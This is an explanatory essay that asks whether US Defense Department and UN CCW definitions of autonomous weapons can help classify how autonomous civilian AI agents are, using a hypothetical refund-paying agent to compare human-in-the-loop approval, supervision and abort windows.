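# Can definitions of autonomous weapons help classify the autonomy of civilian AI agents?

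## What it means to classify autonomy in weapons and in software

A machine's autonomy is the extent to which it operates without a person directing it. Classifying that autonomy means assigning the machine to a category, which may be a word ("semi-autonomous") or a number on a scale. The US Department of Defense has had such categories for weapons since 2012. Since 2014, governments have also argued about how to define an autonomous weapon under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose parties decide by consensus. More recently, AI companies and researchers have faced a similar problem with AI agents, which are AI models that have tools and a goal and take a series of actions with some freedom over how they do so. Agents write code, fill in web forms and spend money, and several competing scales now exist for how autonomous they are. The weapons debate began about a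 decade earlier, so some of it may apply to agents.

Classifying a system by its autonomy usually has consequences. Horowitz (2025), who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the US policy in 2023, explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that senior officials must review some kinds of autonomous weapon two additional times, once before the weapon enters the acquisition system and again before anyone fields it. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) calls for an outright ban on fully autonomous weapons, which US policy does not impose, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes. For software, Liu, Saxena and Asthana's *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) gives companies a way to score the agents they build in-house. It automatically places an agent at the top autonomy level in its high-risk tier, where the recommended controls include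 third-party validation. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose certificates in which an outside body states the highest level at which an agent may operate, so that other developers can check it before connecting their own agents. A regulator could also require developers to report accidents involving agents classified at certain levels.

These uses call for different definitions. A ban needs a wide category, because otherwise people could evade it by adding a token supervisor. Human Rights Watch accordingly counted a weapon with a human overseer as fully autonomous if the supervision was limited enough. A review needs a narrower category, because one that included every guided missile would overwhelm the reviewers. A reporting duty needs a definition that people can apply quickly after an accident, when many facts are still missing. A certificate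 is useful only to the extent that it predicts behaviour. Sellers will want whichever classification is more profitable, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that defence contractors often describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. The same article criticises the lack of a settled meaning for "autonomous weapons", which is surely partly due to people using the term for different purposes.

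### The targeting cycle and how an agent works

Armed forces call the steps of an attack the targeting cycle, or the kill chain. Versions differ in length, but this section uses four steps. A person or machine must find an object (a blip on radar, a shape in a camera image), identify it (a tank, and an enemy one), select it as the target, and engage it, meaning use force against it. A machine can do any of these steps while people do the others. Software on a reconnaissance drone may find and identify objects while people do the rest, and a guided missile may engage a target that a pilot has selected. The Israeli Harpy drone carried out all four steps as early as the 1990s, detecting enemy radar transmitters and attacking them.

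In practice, a weapon can be autonomous in some steps but not in others. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 drone raid on Russian airfields, operators still chose the final targets on their screens, according to Just Security. But software could correct the drones' course after they lost the radio signal, identify and rank targets by computer vision, and detonate the drones on impact.

An AI agent also works in steps. Its core is a model, usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text but cannot act on the world by itself. Ordinary software, often called the harness, gives the model a goal and a list of tools, which are functions such as "search the web", "run this code" or "send this payment". When the model requests a tool, the harness runs it and returns the result, and the model then makes its next request. This repeats until the task is finished or a stopping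 condition is met. Permissions are the rules that determine which requests the harness runs immediately, which it holds until a person answers a permission prompt, and which it refuses.

A model's autonomy can't be judged from the model alone, because the same model can sit inside an agent that only drafts emails or one that also sends them. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) treats the model, its harness and the organisation's own limits together as the unit of assessment. Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy, the extent to which an agent is designed to run without its user's involvement, from agency, its capacity to carry out intentional actions, which depends on its tools. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background with nobody watching has high autonomy and low agency. An agent that has many tools but keeps stopping to ask its user has low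 autonomy and high agency.

### In, on and out of the loop

The most common way to describe a person's role is by their position relative to a "loop" of decisions. Human Rights Watch gave the three standard definitions for weapons in 2012. A weapon with a human in the loop delivers force only on a human command. A weapon with a human on the loop selects targets and delivers force by itself, but an operator oversees it and can override it. A weapon with a human out of the loop selects targets and delivers force without any human input. Just Security roughly equates "in the loop" with the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" with its operator-supervised category.

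Software people use the same words. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, cites IBM on human-in-the-loop AI alongside scholars of the law of war, and the scoring sheet that Liu and colleagues give to companies rates an agent low on autonomy if a human must be in the loop for every action, medium if a human on the loop can intervene, and high if there is no real-time oversight. (Programmers muddy things a little by also calling the agent's own cycle of steps a loop. An agent can go round that loop dozens of times between one human approval and the next.)

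The term "human in the loop" is ambiguous because a person can be in more than one loop. Horowitz gives the example of a future missile that someone fires into an area without communications and that then searches for its own target using computer vision. Nobody can overrule the missile after launch, so the human is out of the loop for that single shot. But a commander authorised the attack and an operator fired the missile, so humans are still in the loop for the mission as a whole. American policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains in a separate note that this does not mean a human in the loop. A person who assesses the situation and decides to deploy the weapon can satisfy the policy. Horowitz would drop the loop terms from the discussion of autonomous weapons.

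Although Horowitz wants the US military to field more autonomous systems and regards talk of humans "in the loop" as an obstacle, the ambiguity is real, and it applies equally to software. In the mission-level sense, a manager who switched on a payments agent in January has exercised judgment over every payment it makes in June.

A system's level of autonomy can also change from minute to minute. The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has protected US Navy ships since 1980, is normally under an operator's direct control. If more missiles come in than a person can track, the operator switches the same hardware to an automatic mode, and it engages them itself.

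### A ten-level scale from 1978

Both families of definitions descend in part from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Human divers were reaching the limits of safe depth and fully autonomous robots did not exist, so Sheridan and Verplank considered how an operator at the surface and a computer should divide the work. Their answer included a scale of ten levels, which Shneiderman's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reprints in the form most later writers use.

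At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer offers all the options, at level 3 it offers a shortlist, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. From level 7 upward it acts without waiting for the person. It always informs the person afterward at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person.

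The step from level 5 to level 6 is especially important. An operator might see much the same screen at both levels, with a proposed action and a couple of buttons, but if the operator doesn't respond, the action goes ahead only at level 6.

Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, presented a five-level scale to the CCW's group of government experts. At the first four levels, in order, a human deliberates before any attack, picks from a list, must approve the attack, or has limited time to veto it. At the fifth, a program attacks without human involvement. Sharkey, who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, rejects the timed veto for weapons because the attack takes place unless somebody intervenes. For software, Liu and colleagues start their history of graduated levels with Sheridan and Verplank, then adopt Feng and colleagues' five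 levels, which are roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. None of these is a timed veto. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes another agent scale, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted from the motor industry's levels of driving automation.

The scale has long had serious critics. For *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of "levels of autonomy" and found them counter-productive. It thought most of the resulting roadmaps rested on popularised versions of Sheridan's early work. Sheridan had meant his levels as a vocabulary for describing how a human and a machine shared the work at a given moment, but planners used them to assign a single level to a whole vehicle. A mission involves many functions at once, and the split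 between human and computer can differ for each function and change during the mission.

Shneiderman calls a single scale from human control to computer control "mind-limiting" because it leaves no place for a highly automated machine that also gives people a lot of control. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had already partly addressed this problem in 2000 by splitting automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. These stages correspond fairly well to find, identify, select and engage, and they suggest rating a system at each stage instead of giving it one number. That seems plainly better for an engineer, but a reviewer or a court still needs a yes or a no, and separate ratings don't provide one until somebody decides which stage counts.

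### The refund agent

To compare the two cases, suppose a retailer runs a "refund agent" that reads customers' complaints and pays refunds. Its tools are the complaints inbox, the order database and a payment service. Each payment appears on a clerk's screen when the agent issues it and settles thirty minutes later. The clerk can cancel it until it settles. The retailer can also switch on a permission prompt, which makes the agent wait for the clerk's approval before issuing any payment.

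| In a weapon | In the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Find a possible target | Pick a complaint out of the inbox |
| Identify it | Match it to a customer and an order |
| Select it | Settle on this customer for a refund |
| Engage it | Issue the payment |
| Abort window | The delay before the payment settles |
| Target verification | The clerk's approval |

The abort window is the time between when a person could first notice an action and when it can no longer be stopped. For the refund agent, it is at most thirty minutes, and it may be ten if the clerk's screen refreshes only every twenty minutes. The window does not depend on who approved the payment. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) makes the general point that whether anyone can undo an action depends on the action itself, regardless of who authorised it.

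Target verification means checking, before acting on a target, that it is what it is believed to be. Treating the clerk's approval as verification is generous, because a clerk can authorise a payment by clicking "approve" without opening the order. Feng and colleagues list this sort of rubber-stamping among the unsolved problems of agents that ask for sign-off.

When the prompt is on, the refund agent is at level 5 of the 1978 scale and the clerk is in the loop. When the prompt is off and the clerk is watching the screen, the agent is at level 6 and the clerk is on the loop. If the clerk then goes home for the weekend and leaves the agent running, the clerk is in practice out of the loop, even though no setting has changed.

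The comparison leaves out that a wrong engagement can kill someone, while a wrong refund only costs money. The law also differs. Weapons fall under the law of war, which includes duties to protect civilians, while refunds fall under consumer law and the retailer's own policies. One can usually count engagements and say when each began, but many agents have open-ended tasks, such as "sort out the billing system", in which they take hundreds of small actions and no single action corresponds to an engagement. The refund agent is more like a weapon than most agents are in this respect, since one can count its payments too.

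### When a definition survives and when people can game it

A criterion in a definition is worth keeping if it meets two conditions. First, different people with the same facts about a real system must classify it the same way. Second, the criterion must remain meaningful once people have a reason to avoid it. A criterion is gameable if a change of wording, settings or paperwork changes a system's classification without changing what the system does.

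Suppose the retailer's auditors decide to inspect every agent that "makes payments on its own". The retailer could avoid inspection by renaming the refund agent a "refund recommendation tool" and adding a short script that accepts every recommendation. The same customers would get the same money at the same time, so the criterion is gameable. If the retailer instead switches on the permission prompt and gives the clerk enough time to read each order, the system ought to change category because the clerk now decides, even though only the settings have changed.

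Real cases fall between these two. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an "operator on the loop". But in a 2023 interview, its chief executive described an operator who must make the final call on each engagement, which, according to Just Security, would put the human in the loop. If crews do work that way, "semi-autonomous" fairly describes the drone in use, but a new operating procedure could make that description false without any change to the drone.

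Similarly, some AI companies' safety frameworks set risk thresholds for agents by what they can complete autonomously, such as earning their own revenue. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that earns money alone would count as more dangerous than one that needs a single simple approval to do so, although the risks are much the same. A developer could therefore stay under such a threshold by adding an approval step.

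Criteria based on conduct are harder to evade in this way, but they take more work to apply because someone has to watch the system run. Feng and colleagues sketch a test that starts with no human help and adds a little in each round until the agent succeeds. By their count, placing an agent at the lowest level would take five complete rounds.

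## The Pentagon's three categories of weapon autonomy

The US Department of Defense sets out its categories in Directive 3000.09, its internal policy on autonomy in weapons. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed the first version in November 2012, and Kathleen Hicks, one of his successors, approved a rewritten one in January 2023. The directive binds the armed services and the Pentagon's agencies, but it isn't a law, so the department can change it without congressional approval.

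### The definitions

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets" with no further action by an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon designed so that operators can stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Supervised weapons are therefore a subset of autonomous ones, although people often treat them as an intermediate category. In its automatic mode, the Phalanx gun is an autonomous weapon even if a sailor is ready to switch it off.

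A semi-autonomous weapon system "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. As long as the operator makes that selection, the system can find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, decide when to fire and steer itself to the target.

The category also includes "fire and forget" missiles, some of which lock on to a target only after launch. Such a missile has a seeker, a sensor that switches on during flight and searches the area in view. The seeker may be unable to distinguish the tank the crew selected from another tank. The missile still counts as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics and procedures make it as likely as possible that the selected target is the only one in view. Its classification therefore depends partly on how people aim and time the shot. If the same crew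 fired the same missile into an area where they only expected to find some tanks, the missile would be hard to call semi-autonomous.

Under the Pentagon's definitions, a weapon is autonomous if it *can* select targets, but semi-autonomous if its makers or users *intend* it to engage only targets an operator has selected. A drone that can select its own targets, but whose owners intend to use it only on those an operator has selected, seems to meet both definitions. A flowchart in the 2023 version of the directive resolves the overlap by intent, since a weapon "only intended to be used" as semi-autonomous skips the extra review.

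Both definitions rely on selecting a target. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) defined target selection as the determination that a target "is to be engaged". In 2023 the definition changed to the "identification" of a target for engagement. The older wording was clearer because it described a decision. "Identification" is also the name of an earlier step in the targeting cycle, which software can complete without anyone having decided to attack. The words "for engagement" presumably preserve the distinction between identifying a target and deciding to attack it, but the new wording is more open to dispute.

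A specific target group is a discrete set of targets, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks. The 2023 glossary explicitly excludes a general class of targets, or a type such as one model of tank, although Just Security treats this exclusion as something the Pentagon's examples only suggest. The sentence stating the exclusion is probably the most useful in the glossary, because without it an operator could "select" every tank of a certain model within a hundred miles, and a weapon that hunted them down by itself would pass as semi-autonomous. The definition doesn't specify how closely a group must stay together, for instance if the formation scatters before the weapon arrives.

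The refund agent is fairly easy to classify under these definitions. With the permission prompt on, the agent is semi-autonomous because the clerk selects each customer who gets a refund. With the prompt off, it is autonomous, and it is also operator-supervised if thirty minutes is long enough for the clerk to cancel a bad payment. Oddly, it remains operator-supervised when the clerk goes home for the weekend, because the definition depends on what the design allows an operator to do, not on whether an operator is present.

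### What the label does

A weapon's category affects how many senior officials must approve it. Under the 2023 directive, three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding, unless an exemption applies. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second. These approvals are in addition to the testing and legal review that every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must go through.

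Before development, the officials mostly review designs and plans. They check, among other things, that the design keeps engagements within the time and area that commanders intend, that it accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. Before fielding, testers must have tried the weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy's likely countermeasures, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it acts in unintended ways. A new version needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved.

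The Department of Defense exempts four groups of weapons from the senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, if they have no mode in which anyone intends them to work autonomously.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft, against attacks that are "time-critical" (too fast to wait) or "saturation" (too many at once). They can engage only materiel, meaning equipment and not people.
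- Operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations, again by engaging only materiel.
- Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming, against materiel.

The Phalanx is exempt when it defends a crewed ship from incoming missiles. The navy would need the senior review to use the gun in the same automatic mode against people. Commanders need specific approval to use an exempt weapon outside the terms of its exemption. To decide whether a weapon deserved extra scrutiny, the Pentagon always considered its autonomy category together with what it was for, what it would hit, how much harm it could do and whether somebody could stop it. A company that copied only the three category names for its software agents would leave out much of the policy.

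A weakness of the exemptions is that the part of the military that wants a weapon can be the first to judge whether it needs review. The directive calls for a written determination that a weapon is exempt, once before development and again before fielding, which at least leaves a record. A working group with members from across the Pentagon can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only when a service or agency asks. Because the exemptions depend on how people intend to use a weapon, a programme office determined to avoid review could describe its intentions in a way that qualifies for an exemption.

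The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", if one of the senior officials involved asks for this.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

Officials described the 2023 rewrite as modest. Garamone (2023) wrote in the Pentagon's news report, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, that the core of the policy "remains unchanged", and attributed the update to changes in technology, the department's structure and the security environment. According to Breaking Defense, the document grew from 15 pages to 24, mostly because it added ethical principles, the flowchart and the working group, and it imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

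That is mostly right, but several of the smaller changes affect which weapons need review or what their designers must do.

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The person involved | "Human operator" | "Operator", which the glossary defines as a person |
| Specific target group | No definition | A discrete group; a class or type of target does not count |
| Exempt defensive weapons | Those defending crewed bases and platforms, if they do not select humans as targets | Adds networked defence and the defence of uncrewed vehicles; materiel targets only |
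| Loss of communications | A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not start selecting its own targets | No equivalent rule |
| Waiver | Cannot remove the review's requirement for legal review | No stated exception for legal review |

Removing the word "human" changes little, because an operator is still a person. The change to the waiver also has little effect. The 2023 version drops the sentence that protected legal review, but a separate paragraph, which the waiver doesn't cover, still requires the services to conduct one.

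The rule on lost communications is a more serious omission. The Department of Defense's 2012 version required a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform to be designed so that, if the radio link failed, it would not engage targets that no operator had selected. Although a semi-autonomous weapon is by definition intended to engage only selected targets, an intention is harder to test than a design requirement, which engineers can check by cutting the link and watching what the weapon does. Links also fail constantly in modern war because jamming is common.

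The new exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is also broader than the older one for crewed ships and bases, because it isn't limited to time-critical or saturation attacks. A supervised weapon that protects a drone boat can skip the senior review even if it faces a single, slow threat.

### Human judgment without a human in the loop

American policy does not require a human in the loop, although people often say it does. In June 2026 NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported a Defense Department official describing the directive as requiring one. The word "loop" appears in neither version of the directive. If a person had to approve every engagement, there would be no autonomous weapons for senior officials to review, and no reason to exempt the Phalanx.

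The directive requires weapons to be designed so that their commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The Congressional Research Service has explained that a person can exercise that judgment in deciding to deploy the weapon. Weapons in every category must meet this standard, so it can't be used to tell autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones. It applies equally to a guided missile whose crew has picked out one particular tank and to a weapon that searches for its own targets.

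It is also deliberately vague. Just Security cites a 2016 statement by the US mission to the United Nations that the right level of judgment varies with the environment in which a weapon operates. That is reasonable, since defending a ship at sea and attacking vehicles in a town call for different precautions. But it means that two reviewers could honestly disagree about whether the same weapon passes.

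The directive does not ban autonomous weapons and was not meant to. Human Rights Watch published its call for a ban in November 2012, two days before Carter signed the directive. In a review the following April, it objected that the policy was temporary, could be waived by officials and contained some ambiguous terms. The Pentagon has never claimed that the policy was a ban. When the revision came out, Horowitz told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" and instead sets requirements (Breaking Defense, 2023).

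Horowitz's reply is accurate, but he concedes the critics' main point that any autonomous weapon could in principle be approved. They still disagree about whether a demanding review is enough. Outsiders can't easily judge this because the directive doesn't require the Pentagon to publish which weapons it has approved, rejected or exempted from review. Just Security says there are no reports of the US military deploying fully autonomous offensive weapons, but also that the Pentagon has not directly denied doing so.

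### Why cyber weapons are missing

The first item on the directive's list of exclusions is "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". The 2012 version has the same exclusion in slightly different words. Both versions also exclude mines, unguided munitions and unarmed platforms. The 2023 version adds an exclusion for autonomous systems that are not weapon systems.

The directive therefore leaves out the military systems that most resemble civilian AI agents. For example, a program could move through an enemy's network, decide which computers to disable and disable them. It would select and engage targets in much the same sense as the Harpy drone, but the directive would not require a label or senior review for it.

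Lack of physical force can't explain the exclusion, because the directive also covers "non-kinetic" force, and the 2012 version gives electronic attack as an example. A drone that picks out an enemy radar by itself and jams it is an autonomous weapon system, though it can skip the senior review. The directive doesn't apply to malware that reaches the same radar through its network and shuts it down, even though the radar stops working in both cases.

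Neither version gives a reason. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 policy, gives a bureaucratic one in his book *Army of None* (2018). A new policy on autonomy was already going to be hard to get through the Pentagon, and including cyber operations would have involved many more offices and might well have prevented its approval. The group did not consider autonomous cyber weapons unimportant. Another possible reason is that when code copies itself from machine to machine, it is harder to say what the target is or when the engagement begins. But Scharre's explanation has nothing to do with whether the definitions would work for software.

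This is a problem for anyone who wants to apply the Pentagon's categories to agents. For more than a decade, officials have applied the directive to missiles, guns and drones. The most useful decisions to copy would have been whether an operator who approves an attack on a network has selected a "specific target group", and how different an updated program must be before it needs a new review, but the policy gave officials no occasion to make them.

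Software that only proposes targets may also fall outside the directive. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that US Central Command used Anthropic's AI model Claude in Operation Epic Fury through Palantir's Maven Smart System platform. Such a platform doesn't fire anything, and if it isn't a weapon system, the exclusion the Pentagon added in 2023 applies to it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that links the steps of an attack as a weapon system in its own right.

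### The Anthropic dispute and the order to revise

In 2026 the definitions became part of a public fight. On January 9 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a policy requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States. The Pentagon responded in February and March with what the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

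Directive 3000.09 could not have settled this dispute, because "fully autonomous" is not one of its categories. The phrase could mean any weapon the Pentagon calls autonomous, which includes the Phalanx in automatic mode, or only weapons that nobody supervises, which excludes it. A contract that used the phrase without defining it would leave unclear which weapons the two sides had agreed to cover.

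The two sides also wanted different kinds of limits. "Any lawful use" includes lawful uses of autonomous weapons. The directive adds a review, but the Pentagon can waive or rewrite its own directive. The Pentagon could not lift Anthropic's safeguard by itself, which is presumably why both sides cared so much about it.

On June 5 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. The memorandum offers little guidance on the new version's content. The update must ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command and be consistent with the memorandum's general policy of adopting AI faster while keeping it reliable and controllable. The memorandum does not mention the definitions of the three categories.

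The memorandum also requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable or block the use of an AI system that the military depends on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, connected the memorandum directly to the dispute.

The short deadline worried Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks to American and allied troops if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or made it harder for commanders to exercise judgment. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) first reported the letter.

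The 90 days ended on September 3. As of early December 2026, the 2023 directive appears to be the latest public version, though the Pentagon may have finished a revision without releasing it. On September 30, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. It is due to begin initial operations by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

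Congress may set some of the rules itself. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the existing review process into law, so that a future secretary could not simply drop it. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds specific requirements. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system and to intervene or shut it down, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its target selection. The bill would also create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology.

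These requirements would be much easier to check than the current standard, since an inspector can find out whether a weapon has a shutdown command or keeps a log. But nobody can supervise a weapon like Horowitz's missile after launch. If every autonomous weapon must allow an operator to supervise it and intervene, either the Pentagon would have to give up such weapons, or lawyers would have to argue that supervision before launch is enough, which would bring back much of the ambiguity the draft is supposed to remove.

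## The characterisation that 128 states agreed in 2026

The CCW is a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its parties can add a protocol only by consensus, so one objection can block it. On September 4, 2026, their Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) agreed on a description of a lethal autonomous weapon system, as part of a longer list of possible rules. The convention has 128 parties, and consensus means only that none of them objected to the description, not that all of them voted for it.

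### From informal talks to a rolling text

The parties to the convention took up the subject in 2013, when they asked their chairperson to hold an informal meeting of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The experts first met in 2014. In 2016 the parties set up the GGE, which is open to all of them and consists largely of diplomats and their legal and military advisers. By 2019 the group had settled on eleven guiding principles, including that people remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons. It still had not agreed which weapons the principles covered.

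In 2023 the parties told the group to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", a mandate quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). States would draft the contents of an agreement before deciding whether it would be a treaty. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, produced a "rolling text" in 2024 and kept revising it as states commented. For the 2026 sessions, the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists two rolling texts, two draft reports and two sets of suggestions from the chair. In September 2025, 42 states said the text was good enough to start negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did. With the mandate about to run out, In den Bosch had warned in March 2026 that the group urgently needed to make progress, Reuters reported (Le Poidevin, 2026).

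States called the description a "working characterisation" and mostly avoided the word "definition". Pakistan's delegate explained on August 31 that the paragraph identifies the systems the text covers but doesn't prohibit or permit anything, because the prohibitions and regulations come later, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Czechia's delegate also said the group was not trying to establish a legal definition, according to the United Nations transcript for that afternoon.

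Calling the paragraph a "characterisation" rather than a "definition" let governments accept it without conceding that any of their own weapons were unlawful. It also postponed the question of scope until they knew what burdens the rules would place on them. Not everyone kept to the distinction: Australia's delegate called the paragraph a "working definition", and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, praised the July draft's version as "a workable and principled definition" in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

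### The wording of paragraph 25

The characterisation is in paragraph 25 of the group's report. The legal scholar Aurel Sari quotes its main sentence in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). That sentence differs in several places from the December draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025).

| | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the system consists of | "a functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components" | "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" |
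| What it can do | "can identify, select, and engage a target" | "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" |
| With what result | Nothing | "in a way that results in loss of life" |
| The person's role | "without intervention by a human operator in the execution of these tasks" | "without intervention by a human being operating the system" |

Several states wanted the opening words to cover a weapon whose sensors, computers and launchers are in different places. Russia and Mexico thought "functionally integrated" did this well. The US delegate said the term "really doesn't work for us", and Israel's delegate feared it would cover outside sources of information that a weapon merely uses. In den Bosch replaced it with "operate together", which he said meant the same thing in simpler words. Sari doubts that the two terms mean the same, because parts of a loose network can operate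 together even if nobody designed them as one system.

The small change from "can" to "capable of" settled an argument. China, India and Israel wanted the paragraph to refer to what a system is designed to do. Switzerland's delegate objected that this would shift attention from a weapon's abilities to its stated purpose, and Norway's called design intent "a very fickle thing to prove". The convention's protocol on incendiary weapons already covers only munitions "primarily designed" to set fire to objects or burn people, so governments can argue that it leaves out white phosphorus shells, which burn people badly but which armies class as smoke or signalling rounds. India acknowledged that "primarily designed" had caused disputes, but thought "designed to" would be safer without "primarily".

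To qualify, a system must be able to identify, select and engage a target. Norway called this a big concession, because in earlier versions a weapon could qualify without identifying its target. South Africa wanted the text to say "positively identify". Norway replied that this would exclude weapons that are bad at identifying targets, and that these weapons should cause the most concern. The final text does not include "positively".

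States found it harder to agree on lethality. In December the word "lethal" appeared in the weapon's name but not in the description of what the weapon does. Russia argued that the group's mandate was about lethal weapons, and that a description with no mention of death would also cover attacks that only damage infrastructure. The United States, India and Israel also wanted lethality in the main sentence. Opponents replied that the law of war protects people from injury as well as death. Panama's delegate asked whether a weapon would still count if a civilian lost a limb to it but survived.

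In den Bosch proposed "with lethal force" on August 31. The next day several states said they would prefer just "with force", according to the United Nations transcript, and the group settled on "in a way that results in loss of life". On its own, that wording seems to classify a weapon by what happened in a particular attack, and Norway had already objected that nobody should have to wait until a weapon has fired to know how to classify it. Under sub-paragraph B, however, a lethal autonomous weapon remains one even if somebody uses it only to injure people or destroy objects.

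But the weapon must still be capable of killing. Belgium had warned that a lethality criterion could exclude cyber weapons, and the final text probably does exclude most of them. Like the Pentagon's directive, the UN description therefore gives little guidance on software that attacks other software.

The final phrase refers to the person operating the system. Someone who chose the target a day earlier isn't operating it, so the group dealt with planners separately in sub-paragraph A. The December draft had one sentence on this, and the 2026 text has two. Under the first, a system stays within the characterisation even if a person designed it, programmed it or otherwise determined a set of potential targets or their characteristics. The second makes an exception if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined the specific target or "specific group of targets".

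Brazil understood the exception as a way to leave out fire-and-forget missiles, which have existed for decades and arrive soon after somebody picks their target. But it worried about loitering munitions, armed drones that circle an area while they search for something to attack. They might search for an assigned target for hours or days, and the situation on the ground could change considerably in that time. Brazil therefore wanted the exception to apply only if people had also determined "the time and circumstances of the engagement".

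In den Bosch proposed "the moment of engagement" instead. Israel objected that what matters is who chooses the target, not when the weapon strikes it. China's delegate pointed out that since the First World War armies have had weapons that go off only when something triggers them, so their operators can't know the moment in advance. Singapore sensibly noted that people can anticipate the circumstances of a future attack but can't determine them.

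Sub-paragraph C allows states to revise the characterisation later and to add or remove particular types of system. This matters for defensive weapons such as the Phalanx, which in automatic mode appears to fit paragraph 25 because it picks its own targets from a broad class and its shells can kill. Czechia had asked the group not to include air and missile defences automatically, but paragraph 25 has no list of exempt defensive weapons like the Pentagon's.

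### The chair's statement and Türkiye's reservations

On September 4, shortly before the group adopted its report, In den Bosch read out the understandings on which it had worked, according to the United Nations transcript. He said that the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them, including the manner of engagement. This answers Norway's worry about lethality, because a system that is able to kill can count even if it has never killed anyone. He also said that neither the purpose a system was designed for nor its primary function decides whether it counts. The group had considered proposals to use such criteria and "did not adopt" them.

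In den Bosch then explained that, for the exception in sub-paragraph A, a particular formation that the attackers have picked out counts as a specific group of targets, but a class of targets does not. The Pentagon's 2023 glossary makes almost the same distinction.

Without that explanation, the exception could have removed most of the paragraph's effect because, as Pakistan had pointed out, armed forces usually describe groups of targets by their characteristics. The ICRC, Brazil and others had asked for the wording "group of specific targets" so that the exception would not cover groups described that way. In den Bosch refused, saying the change would make the word "group" pointless, and addressed their concern in his statement instead.

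A statement by a chair is weaker than agreed text, though. Under the normal rules of interpretation, even a finished treaty's drafting record serves mainly to confirm a reading or clarify unclear wording. A government that wanted a wider exception could still argue that the text supports it.

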